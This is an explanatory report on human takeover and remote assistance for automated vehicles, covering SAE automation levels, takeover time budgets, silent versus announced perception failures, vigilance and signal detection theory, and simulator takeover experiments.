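# Human takeover and remote assistance when automated vehicles cannot trust their perception

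## Who takes over when an automated vehicle cannot trust its perception

An automated vehicle senses the road with cameras, radar and often lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Software then assigns labels to what the sensors detect, such as a car, a pedestrian or a patch of shadow. Sometimes the label is wrong, or the software isn't confident enough in any label to act on it. Designers have to decide in advance who handles these cases. It may be the person in the driver's seat, a trained employee who rides along, or a remote worker, though some vehicles stop instead.

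Suppose a car is travelling at 100 km/h and a pale object lies in its lane 150 metres ahead. The object may be an empty bag, which the car can drive over, or a lump of concrete, which it cannot. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) describes a version of this case in which the vehicle has stopped and a remote assistant recognises the bag through its cameras. At just under 28 metres a second, the moving car would reach the object in 5.4 seconds. With hard braking at 7 metres per second squared, it needs about 55 metres to stop, so it must start braking within 3.4 seconds of the object's appearance. The speed, distance and braking rate are illustrative.

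### The levels of automation

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels according to who does which part of the driving. The fallback, in the last column of the table, is the response to a failure or to the car leaving its operational design domain. This domain is the set of conditions the system was designed for, such as motorways in dry weather or one district of a city.

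| Level | Name | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road and responds | Who performs the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No automation | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Driver and system share | Driver | Driver |
| 2 | Partial automation | System | Driver | Driver |
| 3 | Conditional automation | System | System | A driver who stands ready |
| 4 | High automation | System | System | System |
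| 5 | Full automation | System, wherever a person could drive | System | System |

Level 2 is supervised automation, in which the car steers and brakes but the driver must watch throughout. From Level 3 upwards, the hardware and software are called an automated driving system because they do all of the driving while switched on.

Manufacturers assign these levels based on design intent rather than measurement, and SAE International holds that no set of tests could conclusively verify a level. A driver who has fallen asleep in a Level 3 car is therefore still its designated fallback. Whether the designated person actually responds is an empirical question.

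### One object, six arrangements

In supervised automation, the driver has to see the pale object, judge it and brake. The car may give no warning, since a Level 2 feature cannot recognise or respond to some events. The driver has 3.4 seconds in theory but probably less in practice, because someone whose car usually brakes for obstacles may well wait a moment to see whether it will brake this time.

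In conditional automation, the driver may read or watch a film while the automated driving system monitors the road. The system alerts the driver to the object with a takeover request, a signal to resume driving. UN Regulation 157, which governs automated lane keeping, calls this a transition demand and requires the car to suspend anything else on the driver's screens when it issues one, according to the copy on MarkLines, an automotive information site. The system keeps driving until the driver takes control, for "at least several seconds" in SAE International's wording. At this level of automation, the system is also responsible for responding to sudden hazards, so the car should slow for an object it has detected even if the driver has not looked up. If it holds its speed, the driver has at most 5.4 seconds, because the system cannot issue the request before its sensors detect the object.

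A company that tests a driverless car on public roads often puts a safety driver behind the wheel. The system does all the driving and is designed to handle its own failures, but the safety driver watches the road as if it could not, and takes control when it errs. The car is still Level 4 if the finished product is intended to be. The safety driver's job, though, resembles that of a driver supervising automation, often with no signal and with the same 3.4 seconds. Unlike that driver, the safety driver has been trained by an employer and is paid to watch.

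A driverless taxi has nobody on board to alert, so it stops short of the object and sends a request to a remote assistant, who looks through the cameras, recognises the bag and tells the vehicle to proceed. The automated driving system monitors the road and does all the steering and braking throughout. The time pressure is also lower. The car is already stationary when the assistant starts to look, so an answer that takes 20 seconds mostly causes delay, provided that the drivers behind notice the stopped car. If no answer comes, the vehicle must respond on its own. Interiano explained in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (2026) that a truck operated by the trucking company Aurora would make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway.

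In remote driving, a distant person controls the steering, brakes or accelerator. A remote assistant may draw a new path around roadworks, and SAE International still counts this as assistance if the automated driving system follows the path itself and responds to events along the way. If a child ran out, the vehicle's own system would have to brake during remote assistance, whereas a remote driver would have to see the child over a video link and brake. During a delay of 0.2 seconds (an illustrative figure), a vehicle at 100 km/h travels more than 5 metres.

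A remote driver may watch the road from the start or wait for a takeover request. A remote driver who answers a request from the moving car in the example has 5.4 seconds, minus the delay, to respond. There is no such time limit when fetching a broken-down delivery vehicle from the side of a campus road, another of SAE International's examples.

At Levels 4 and 5, the car may not need a human to take over, because the system must be able to reach a minimal risk condition by itself. This is a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. The system monitors, decides and brakes, and has the same 3.4 seconds in which to begin. The right kind of stop depends on the place and the fault. BSI's *Minimal risk condition*, an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, gives the examples of a car with a minor sensor fault on a highway, which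 might pull onto the hard shoulder, and a slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward lidar, which might stop at once. Draft guidance for new UN rules, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, allows for a stop in lane, on the shoulder, off the highway or in the nearest parking spot.

Stopping was right if the object was concrete, but if it was a bag, the car has stopped unnecessarily in a fast lane and somebody must get it moving again. A vehicle that can stop without help may therefore still have remote assistants, whose advice, in SAE International's definition, is meant to let the trip continue.

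A Level 3 car whose driver ignores the takeover request may also stop in its lane. SAE International classes this as a failure mitigation strategy, a function of the vehicle rather than of the automated driving system, and distinguishes it from the minimal risk condition. SAE's taxonomy imposes no requirements, but UN Regulation 157 requires the car to be able to stop if the driver does not respond appropriately. In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global regulations for automated driving systems. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that these systems must perform at least as well as a competent human driver. According to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* (2026), a vendor's summary, a system that depends on a fallback user must verify that the person is ready before handing over, and must bring the car to a safe state if nobody responds.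 According to GlobalAutoRegs, remote intervention belongs to a second phase of the UN's work.

### The takeover timeline

Takeover time runs from the takeover request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking input. Researchers generally detect that input when the steering wheel turns by more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal moves past 10% of its travel, according to *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles. Some studies stop measuring earlier, when the driver's hands return to the wheel, so takeover times from different papers are not always comparable.

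The time budget starts at the same request and runs until the system stops driving or the car reaches the hazard. Subtracting one from the other gives the time in which the driver can still do something useful:

time remaining = time budget − takeover time

The sequence below assumes that the car requests a takeover 150 metres from the pale object and holds its speed until someone brakes. The takeover time of 2.7 seconds is illustrative, though close to the average across published studies.

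| Seconds after the request | Distance to the object | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 m | Takeover request; the time budget starts |
| 2.7 | 75 m | The driver's first deliberate input; takeover time ends |
| 3.4 | 55 m | Last moment at which hard braking can stop the car in time |
| 5.4 | 0 m | A car that has not braked reaches the object; the time budget ends |
| 7.4 | just short of it | A car that began braking at 3.4 seconds comes to rest in a minimal risk condition |

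A driver who needs 2.7 seconds to take over can stop with about 20 metres to spare. One who needs 4 seconds has 39 metres left when braking starts and, if braking is the only option, hits the object at a little over 50 km/h. Both drivers acted within the time budget. A takeover time shorter than the budget therefore does not prove that the takeover was safe, because it measures only when the driver began to act, not whether the action was right or had time to work.

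The table also shows that the system cannot give the driver the full 5.4-second budget before braking automatically. To stop the car before it reaches the object, the system has to start braking at 3.4 seconds.

An earlier takeover request would help, up to a point. Liang and colleagues found that researchers recommend time budgets of 5 to 15 seconds, and 7 seconds is common in experiments. At 100 km/h, even a 7-second budget requires the vehicle to identify the problem from 194 metres away. If the request comes very early, a driver who sees nothing wrong may take it for a false alarm.

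### Announced and silent failures

Every row of that table assumes that the system has issued a request. In an announced failure, the system detects the problem and signals it, as when the software cannot label the pale object and the car alerts the driver. In a silent failure, the system does not detect or announce the problem. In the example, the software labels the concrete as a bag with high confidence, and the car drives on at 100 km/h. The driver has no time budget because the car has issued no request.

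"Failure" here includes lapses by working systems as well as malfunctions. SAE International uses "system failure" only for malfunctions, not for the temporary lapses of a Level 1 or 2 feature that is working within its design limits. It makes little difference to the person in the car whether the system didn't recognise the concrete because a radar broke or because the radar was never good enough.

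A person's ability to catch a silent failure depends on whether they are monitoring the vehicle. SAE International distinguishes monitoring from receptivity with the example of a fire alarm, which a person can notice without having watched it. Safety drivers and drivers in supervised automation monitor the vehicle. Drivers in conditional automation only have to be receptive to takeover requests and evident faults, such as a burst tyre that pulls the car to one side. They may not notice that the system has mislabelled a lump of concrete, because that error has no such physical effect on the car.

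SAE International counts undiagnosed errors of the automation among the events that whoever watches the road has to detect. The driver has this task at Level 2, but the automated driving system has it at Level 3, so the system is responsible for catching its own errors that it has failed to diagnose.

A remote assistant who answers only when asked is no better placed to catch a confident wrong label, because the vehicle has to send the request and such a label does not prompt its software to send one. Even an attentive, well-trained assistant with an excellent video link will be looking at another vehicle, or at none. A company could instead pay people to watch the camera feeds continuously, but that job would be closer to a safety driver's and would bring back the problem of staying alert.

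Some simple algebra makes the limit plain. Let *d* be the share of dangerous perception errors that the system announces, *r* the share of announced errors that a person resolves correctly and in time, and *w* the share of silent errors that a watching person catches. Then:

- a person who responds only on request catches *dr* of all the errors;
- a person who also watches catches *dr* + (1 − *d*)*w*.

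With illustrative values of *d* = 0.9 and *r* = 0.99, the person on request catches 89% of the errors, and raising *r* to 1 would increase that only to 90%. With *r* still at 0.99, adding a watcher who notices half of the silent errors would bring the total to 94%.

One also cannot assume that *r* is close to 1. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes a driverless Waymo car that stopped for a school bus loading children in Austin, Texas, in January 2026. The car signaled its uncertainty by sending a remote assistant a prompt asking whether the bus had its signals on. The assistant wrongly replied "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. No crash followed.

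### The question and the evidence

The question is whether a person is a dependable fallback for an automated vehicle, especially when failures are rare and come without warning. In the terms above, this means finding how large *r* and *w* are for each kind of person and each arrangement.

Psychological theory predicts how people behave when they watch a machine that seldom fails. Controlled experiments, mostly in driving simulators, can measure *r* and *w* directly, and records of deployed vehicles show how drivers and safety drivers behave when the risk is real. For remote assistance, outsiders depend largely on company disclosures and incident reports.

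Silent failures are hard to study because they are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that one occurs every 10,000 hours of driving. If fifty volunteers each drive for an hour, the chance that any of them will meet one is about 1 in 200. Experimenters therefore stage the failure, which makes it thousands of times more frequent than on the road. A volunteer who has met one staged failure is likely to expect another, so each person can be caught by surprise only about once. Even if all fifty catch the failure, the true miss rate could still be nearly 6%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

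On public roads, failures really do surprise people, but they are harder to count. A driver who nudges a drifting car back into its lane may leave no report, and a wrong label that does no harm may leave no trace that anyone reviews. Investigators can count the crashes, but they seldom know how many silent failures people caught, and they cannot work out *w* without that number.

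## Theory: why reliable automation makes failures harder to catch

Decades before anyone sold a car that steers itself, psychologists argued that as automation improves, people get worse at catching the errors that remain. This gave them reason to expect that people would miss silent failures. The argument began in industrial plants, where operators watched control panels and stepped in when the automatic controls failed.

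### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic statement of the argument. A designer who thinks operators are unreliable automates as much as possible. This leaves the operators with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, which tend to be the hardest.

Some of the ironies concern the takeover and therefore affect *r*, the share of announced errors that a person resolves correctly and in time. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting with a few well-timed actions, while a novice overshoots and corrects. This skill fades without practice, so an expert who has only watched for a long time may take over like a novice. Such a person also struggles to tell whether an odd response comes from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsy correction. Something has usually gone wrong by the time they take over, so the task requires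 more skill than normal operation.

Operators also need time to learn what the process is doing. Bainbridge noted that some came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. A driver who looks up from a film has only a few seconds to work out what the vehicle and the surrounding traffic are doing.

Other ironies affect *w*, the share of silent errors that a watching person catches. Citing laboratory studies, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching for more than about half an hour when little happens on a display. So an alarm has to do the monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Some plants made operators write down the readings at intervals, and found that people can copy numbers without taking them in. Automatic controls can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until they no longer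 can. For example, a car might hide a softening tyre by steering against its pull.

Bainbridge's advice depends on how fast a failure unfolds. Where stopping is simple and cheap, the system should stop itself. If a failure unfolds within a few seconds, the system needs a reliable automatic response. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the plant. By that standard, the car should respond on its own to the pale object 150 metres ahead, since there are only 3.4 seconds for braking. Somewhat slower failures can be left to a person who has often practised the response in a realistic simulator. The most successful systems may therefore need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice at work.

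These arguments come from industrial plants and laboratory tasks, and they don't all apply equally well to cars. Most owners of cars with supervised automation still do some driving by hand, so their skills probably fade more slowly than a plant operator's. The arguments about monitoring apply better, because supervising a car that does everything on a motorway is much like watching a display on which little happens.

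### Endsley's conundrum

Mica Endsley, a researcher known for work on situation awareness, gave the argument its modern form in *From Here to Autonomy* (2017). Situation awareness means understanding what is happening around you and what is likely to happen next. Endsley's "automation conundrum" is that adding automation or making it more reliable lowers the situation awareness of the people overseeing it, which makes them less likely to take over successfully.

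Endsley (2018), in *A Model of Human Autonomy Interaction*, traced the loss of awareness to several causes. People who trust a system check it less. Automation may also remove information they used to get from doing the task, such as the feel of the steering. Someone who only watches also takes in less than someone who acts, just as a passenger may not remember a route the driver knows well.

The conundrum combines two claims, that failures are harder to catch when the machine does more of the task and when it seldom fails. Researchers still dispute the first, which holds that more automation improves performance while it works and worsens it when it fails. Supporters call this the lumberjack effect, because the taller the tree, the harder it falls. They base it on a meta-analysis of earlier studies. Jamieson and Skraaning reported data from a simulated process-control task that they said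 contradicted it. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the simulation and its measures were not a proper test. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) answered the criticisms in *The Harder They Fall?* and remained sceptical that the effect applies to complex work. The dispute leaves open whether a Level 3 driver handles a failure worse than a Level 2 driver does. It has less bearing on the effect of rarity, for which there is a separate mathematical argument.

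### What a rational observer does when failures are rare

Suppose a driver is supervising a car that approaches the pale object and has not yet slowed down. The car may be about to brake, or it may have failed to recognise the object. Signal detection theory treats everything the driver sees and feels as evidence of varying strength that something is wrong. The evidence is stronger on average when the car is failing, but its range overlaps with the range when the car is working properly, so any cut-off for intervening produces some mistakes.

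Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) define the two main quantities in *Beyond detection rate*. Sensitivity, written *d′* and unrelated to the *d* of the previous section, is the distance between the average evidence when the car is failing and when it is working. In the simplest version of the theory, this distance is measured in standard deviations of the evidence. The response criterion is the strength of evidence at which the driver acts. When the car is failing, acting is a hit and not acting is a miss. When the car is working, acting is a false alarm and not acting is a correct rejection.

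The best criterion depends on how common failures are and on what each outcome is worth. Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015), in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*, give the expected value of a criterion as:

EV = α[*h* P(hit) + *m* P(miss)] + (1 − α)[*a* P(false alarm) + *j* P(correct rejection)]

Here α is the share of occasions on which the car really is failing, and *h*, *m*, *a* and *j* are the values of the four outcomes. The optimal criterion follows in two steps. Suppose the driver's evidence is *L* times as likely to arise when the car is failing as when it is not. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the car is failing are then *L* × α/(1 − α). Stepping in gains *h* − *m* if it is failing and loses *j* − *a* if it is not, so it pays to step in when:

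*L* > [(1 − α)/α] × [(*j* − *a*)/(*h* − *m*)]

*Atomoxetine modulates the relationship between perceptual abilities and response bias*, a study of monkeys, uses the same threshold. When failures are rare, (1 − α)/α is close to 1/α, so a rational driver should demand evidence about ten times as strong if failures become ten times rarer.

But a crash is far worse than needless braking, which is a reason for the driver to intervene more readily. The figures in the table are illustrative and based on the assumptions that a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, that *d′* is 3, and that the evidence is normally distributed. A "doubtful moment" is any time the driver might wonder whether the car is failing.

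| Doubtful moments that are real failures | Evidence ratio *L* needed | Real failures caught | False alarms when nothing is wrong | Failures missed per million doubtful moments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 93% | 6.7% | 67 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 77% | 1.2% | 23 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 49% | 0.12% | 5 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 21% | 0.007% | 0.8 |

The driver in the last row misses four failures in five without being tired, distracted or careless. Catching more would require too many needless interventions to be worthwhile, given how this example weighs them against misses. The number of missed failures still falls from row to row, because failures become rarer faster than the share missed grows. In this example, a stricter criterion for intervening does not by itself make the more reliable car more dangerous.

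On the road, a stricter criterion often means a later response. Evidence of a failure grows as the car approaches an obstacle without braking, so a driver who wants strong evidence can get it by waiting. At 100 km/h, one second of waiting uses up 28 of the 95 metres available before hard braking must start.

Clearer evidence would help drivers catch more failures. With a *d′* of 4 instead of 3, the driver in the third row of the table would catch 80% of failures rather than 49%. A screen that shows which objects the car has detected might provide that evidence, if the driver looks at it and the software has not confidently mislabelled the object.

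Real drivers don't calculate any of this. Lynn and colleagues note that people in experiments do not easily adjust their criterion to the stated payoffs. People do at least shift in the right direction when a signal is rare. *Adding noise can reduce response biases in addition to improving perceptual performance* describes a tendency to answer "no" when a signal is infrequent. A driver who has never seen the car fail may set α to zero, in which case no amount of evidence would convince them that it is failing.

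### Why attention fades

This simple form of signal detection theory assumes that the driver is looking. There is reason to doubt this, because people get worse at detecting rare signals the longer they watch, an effect called the vigilance decrement.

*Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna et al., 2025) traces the research back to 1943, when Britain's air force wanted to know why its radar operators were missing German submarines. To study the problem, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a clock hand that moved in regular steps and report its occasional double jumps. Over a two-hour watch, their detection rate fell steeply in the first half-hour and more slowly after that. Bainbridge's half-hour limit comes from this work. The limit describes groups better than individuals, because one person's attention seldom follows such a smooth curve.

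One explanation is that watching is hard work that uses up a limited supply of attention faster than the watcher can restore it. As evidence, Hemmerich and colleagues cite experiments in which detection fell further when the task was more demanding, and others in which lack of sleep made the decline worse. *Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination* describes an experiment in which accuracy fell more over time when people also had to hold locations in memory. Drivers do something similar when they keep track of the cars around them.

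The rival explanation, underload, is that watching is so dull that people respond mechanically or start thinking about something else. Hemmerich and colleagues report that people's minds wander more the longer the task goes on, and that in several studies people performed better when researchers made the task more varied or engaging. But *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* points out that early versions of this theory had trouble explaining why people find watching tiring and stressful.

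Experiments with rewards should help show whether attention declines because people get bored or because they deplete a limited supply of it. Money should restore attention if boredom is the cause, whereas people who have depleted their supply should need rest. The result stated in the title of *Anticipation of Monetary Reward Can Attenuate the Vigilance Decrement* favours boredom. However, Hemmerich and colleagues describe the benefit of rewards as brief, and a tired person might also manage a short burst of effort for money.

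Some researchers combine the two explanations. One group found a marked decline under both low and high mental load but not under moderate load, although later studies have not always reproduced this. Another explanation is that the amount of attention stays constant but control over it weakens, so more of it goes to stray thoughts. A related idea is that people unconsciously compare the task with other things they could be doing, and favor those other things when almost nothing happens in the task.

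The decline may also arise partly because people adopt a stricter criterion for reporting a signal. Skinner and Giesbrecht point out that detection rates fall both when people become less sensitive to signals and when their criterion tightens. False alarms can help separate these explanations, because they rise when sensitivity falls and drop when the criterion tightens. In many vigilance experiments, though, people give so few false alarms from the start that researchers cannot see a drop. Several recent studies reviewed by Hemmerich and colleagues link the decline more consistently to criterion shifts and momentary lapses than to lost sensitivity.

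These explanations imply different remedies. If watching depletes attention, safety drivers need shorter shifts and more breaks. If boredom is the problem, they need more to do, and a quiet motorway is worse than a busy street. If the criterion has shifted, they might benefit from encountering failures more often. Bainbridge warned against making the automation fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it. Simulator practice avoids that problem, but drivers may not stay as alert on the road as in a simulator where failures are common.

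Researchers disagree about whether the decrement matters much outside the laboratory. The psychologist Peter Hancock argues that researchers produce it by forcing people to watch something pointless. In one study of mammogram screening, where a miss can be fatal, sensitivity did not decline over time. Hemmerich and colleagues reply that drivers using automation do get worse at detecting critical events, even in realistic settings. The mammogram result is only partly reassuring for cars, because a radiologist has to judge every image, while a supervising driver can go for hours without having to decide anything.

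A break may restore attention that has faded during a shift, but it does not reduce the trust built up over months without a failure. Even at the start of a journey, a rested driver may barely watch a car that has never failed.

### Two routes to a safe outcome

Written as probabilities, the previous section's sum for a watching person gives the chance that any single failure ends safely:

P(safe) = P(flagged) × P(timely takeover if flagged) + P(silent) × P(noticed in time if silent)

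In the earlier illustrative example, the vehicle flags (announces) 90% of its failures, and the human handles 99% of those and notices half of the silent ones. This leaves 5.9% of all failures unhandled, made up of 5 percentage points of silent failures and 0.9 of flagged ones. Silent failures are therefore a tenth of all failures but about 85% of the unhandled ones.

Raising the share of silent failures that people notice from 50% to 60% would gain one percentage point, slightly more than making every flagged takeover succeed. But vigilance theory suggests that this share is the hardest to raise.

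A more promising change is to make the system flag more of its own failures. If it flags 99% instead of 90%, and drivers become so complacent that they notice only a tenth of the silent failures, the unhandled share still falls from 5.9% to 1.9%. This assumes that people go on handling 99% of flagged failures, which they may not. The software faces a signal detection problem too, and a system that flags every slight uncertainty will issue many needless requests. Drivers who have answered dozens of those may respond more slowly to the next one.

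### Fewer failures, more of them missed

The formula describes what happens once a failure has occurred. Total harm also depends on how many failures there are, and this is central to the argument that Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, make about test vehicles with safety drivers. They treat the person and the vehicle as one system. The failures that get past both depend on the vehicle's failure rate multiplied by the share that the person fails to handle. For a given distance, then:

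harm = number of failures × share missed

This version assumes that every missed failure does harm, although another driver may swerve or the car may hit nothing. Koopman and Osyk argue that the two factors are linked, because supervision becomes harder as the automation matures. A company therefore has to show that its safety drivers are alert and respond adequately, and that its vehicle fails in a pattern people can supervise.

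Suppose a test fleet drives the same distance at each of three stages of development. All the figures are illustrative.

| Stage | Failures | Share missed | Harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 100 | 5% | 5 |
| Middle | 20 | 40% | 8 |
| Late | 2 | 60% | 1.2 |

Between the early and middle stages, the vehicle becomes five times as reliable, but harm rises by more than half. The early vehicle makes mistakes so often that its safety driver stays alert. By the middle stage, mistakes are rare enough for the driver's attention to wander, but still frequent enough to be dangerous. A company might then relax its supervision, for instance by lengthening shifts. If that raised the share of errors the driver misses to 60%, harms would rise from 8 to 12.

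By the same arithmetic, sufficiently good automation lowers total harm however badly people supervise it, because the number of harms can't exceed the number of failures. The late stage has only 2 failures, so even if the safety driver slept through both, there would be fewer harms than in either earlier stage. Poor supervision is therefore a reason for caution in the middle stage, but it doesn't count against improving the automation.

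The reply holds only if the distance driven stays the same. A company whose vehicle has reached the late stage will probably want to run more of them, and over ten times the distance, 1.2 harms become 12. It is fairer to compare each stage with the harm ordinary drivers would cause over the same distance. If they would cause 3 harms over the original distance, only the late stage would be safer. The remaining failures may also be worse than the ones engineers have fixed, and a single missed failure can kill, as one did in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

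MITRE (2021), a US non-profit research organisation, goes further than Koopman and Osyk. It suggests that systems relying on human fallback might be more dangerous than fully automated ones, so developers may be unable to use human supervision as a step towards full automation. The two-path formula implies that adding a watcher to an unchanged vehicle can lower the chance of a safe outcome only if the watcher sometimes intervenes wrongly. MITRE's claim is more plausible if the vehicle also changes, because a company that counts on a person to catch errors may release software it would not let drive alone.

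In the example, harm rises in the middle stage only if people miss more than 25% of the 20 failures. Psychology gives good reasons to expect people to miss a larger share as failures become rarer, but no explanation of vigilance predicts whether that share will reach 10% or 40%. Laboratory experiments can measure a miss rate, but only for staged failures. A test fleet in the middle stage would have 20 real failures, and if its safety drivers missed 3 of them, the 95% confidence interval for the true share missed would run from about 3% to 38%. Because that range includes 25%, the company still could not tell whether its more reliable vehicle was also the more dangerous one.

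## Experiments in which the driver is warned

Most takeover experiments stage an announced failure, so they are relevant to *r*, the share of such failures that a person handles correctly and in time. In most of these experiments, the average driver starts to steer or brake within two to four seconds of the warning. Safety depends more on the slowest drivers, but the experiments provide much less information about them.

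### The standard experiment

In these experiments, a volunteer in a driving simulator learns to switch the automation on and off, and practises. The car drives itself while the volunteer does a secondary task, such as reading or playing a game on a tablet. The car then sounds an alert, often because something is blocking the lane, and the volunteer has to stop the task, look up and drive. In *Highly automated driving*, a 2025 experiment, volunteers read a text on a side screen until the car gave a visual alert and a spoken prompt or other sound. They then had eight seconds to press a pedal, turn the wheel or push a button.

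Test-track experiments follow the same plan with a real car on a closed road. The driver feels real motion and some real risk, but few hazards are safe to stage at motorway speed. In both settings, researchers measure how long the driver takes to look at the road, put their hands back on the wheel and make the first deliberate input. They judge the quality of the takeover by how hard the driver brakes or swerves, how close the car comes to the obstacle and whether the driver checks the mirrors.

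The seven-second time budget common in later experiments seems to come partly from *“Take over!” How long does it take to get the driver back into the loop?* (Gold, Damböck and colleagues, 2013). The researchers put 32 BMW employees in a simulated car that drove itself at 120 km/h on a three-lane motorway. They told the volunteers that the system was flawless and needed no monitoring, and gave them a visual search task on a screen. After about 14 minutes on average, the car ahead swerved aside, revealing a crash in the lane, and the alert sounded at the same moment. Half the volunteers had five seconds before they would hit the crashed vehicles, and half had seven. A separate group drove the same road by hand and got no alert.

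According to figures that Liang and colleagues list, volunteers given five seconds' warning made their first deliberate input after 2.10 seconds on average, and those given seven seconds did so after 2.89. The seven-second group therefore used about 0.8 of their two extra seconds before acting, which left 1.2 more for the manoeuvre. Drivers in the five-second group braked more and checked their mirrors less, and three of them stopped completely or swerved onto the hard shoulder unnecessarily.

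Drivers who took over with seven seconds' warning still drove more roughly than people who had been driving all along. Their hardest braking or swerving averaged 5.7 metres per second squared, against 1.8 for manual drivers with the same warning distance. Manual drivers with only five seconds averaged 2.9, even though they had slightly less time left after their first input than the seven-second takeover group, so lack of time can't explain all of the rough driving. Gold and colleagues attribute the rest to the volunteers having to work out the situation from scratch. The five-second manual group had only five people, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

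### Hands on the wheel and awareness of traffic

Drivers put their hands back on the wheel almost by reflex. Liang and colleagues cite two studies in which the time drivers needed to get physically ready hardly varied across takeover scenarios. Partly for this reason, they measure takeover time in their review only up to the driver's first deliberate input. But a driver can steer deliberately without knowing what is in the next lane.

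Gold and colleagues' volunteers took over in time. Many avoided the crash by moving to the middle lane, but only a minority looked over their shoulder first. The lane changes were safe because the experimenters had kept that lane empty. If another car had been in the blind spot, some of these takeovers could have ended in a collision.

Drivers seem to take much longer to regain awareness than control. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* reports one study in which drivers reacted fastest with three seconds' warning but most safely with seven, and another in which situation awareness was best with 16 to 30 seconds. These results are compatible because the studies measured different things. A driver may need two or three seconds to act, several more to act smoothly, and perhaps 15 seconds to know where the surrounding vehicles are.

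Weaver and DeLucia (2020) pooled 51 experiments in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Takeover Performance During Conditionally Automated Driving* and found that the forms of information support tried so far during takeovers made no difference to drivers' performance. They recommended giving drivers more time while the automation is still running.

### How long drivers take

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) is the largest collection of takeover times. It draws 520 mean takeover times, one for each group or condition, from 129 studies with 4,556 volunteers. These means averaged 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

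Much of that range comes from differences between experiments. In one study near the low end, volunteers took an average of 0.87 seconds to brake for a bright red stop sign. The 19.79 seconds came from a study in which the car began a 60-second countdown, so drivers had no reason to hurry. Across the collection, drivers took longer when they had more time. Zhang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing the ability to respond quickly from the motivation to do so. A driver who has a minute may sensibly adjust the seat and check the mirrors first.

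Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, studied takeovers without time pressure, as when a car is about to leave the motorway as planned. Twenty-six people rode in a simulated car at 70 mph in moderate traffic. Every 30 to 45 seconds a recorded voice asked them to take control or give it back, and the experimenters told them to comply only when they felt safe. *Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving*, Eriksson's thesis, reports a median takeover time of 4.57 seconds for drivers who had been watching the road and 6.06 seconds for those who had been reading a magazine. Individual times ranged from 1.97 to 25.75 seconds without the magazine and from 3.18 to 20.99 seconds with it.

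The slowest response came from a driver with nothing to read, so distraction by the magazine cannot explain it. Perhaps that driver was waiting for a gap in the traffic. These times show how long drivers may take to respond to a non-urgent request, not how fast they could respond in an emergency.

### What slows drivers down

Zhang and colleagues also compared conditions within the same study, which isolates the effect of each change better than comparing volunteers from different laboratories.

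| Change in the experiment | Average change in mean takeover time | Number of studies |
|---|---|---|
| Longer time budget | +1.35 s | More than five |
| Holding a device, such as a phone or tablet | +1.33 s | More than five |
| Eyes closed beforehand, compared with staying alert | +1.19 s | Five or fewer |
| Other traffic present | +0.49 s | Five or fewer |
| Visual task with the hands free | +0.29 s | More than five |
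| Request that the driver can anticipate | −0.54 s | Five or fewer |
| Takeover request, compared with none | −0.58 s | More than five |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 s | More than five |
| Sound or vibration, compared with a visual signal alone | −1.41 s | Five or fewer |

*Secondary tasks.* Tasks that occupy the hands seem to delay takeover more than tasks that occupy only the mind. Holding a device added over a second to the mean takeover time, while tasks that used only memory or hearing had no clear effect on it. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment in which drivers needed more time to move their arms from the task to the wheel than to notice and understand the request. Gold and colleagues found no significant difference between a handheld tablet and a screen in the centre console, but they had usable data from only 28 volunteers and could easily have missed one.

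The quality of a takeover matters as well as its speed. Weaver and DeLucia found that secondary tasks made takeovers worse, particularly tasks that use the same faculties as driving. Shi and Bengler (2022) point out that this work covered only Level 3. Most experiments also assign a single task, whereas people left to themselves switch between several. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 32 drivers in *Task-specific versus free-choice non-driving-related tasks* and found that the variety of tasks and frequent switching between them also affected takeovers.

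*Traffic.* In an experiment that Liang and colleagues summarise, young drivers with no secondary task took over in 2.58 seconds on average in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, a later analysis of 51 studies, found instead that takeover times were about 11% shorter for each step up in traffic volume. It suggests that busy roads keep drivers attentive. But studies with heavy traffic may differ from the others in many ways, so experiments that changed only the traffic deserve more weight. Heavy traffic makes a takeover harder, whether or not it lengthens takeover time. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), drivers braked harder and came closer to a collision when traffic density rose from 0 to 20 vehicles per kilometre.

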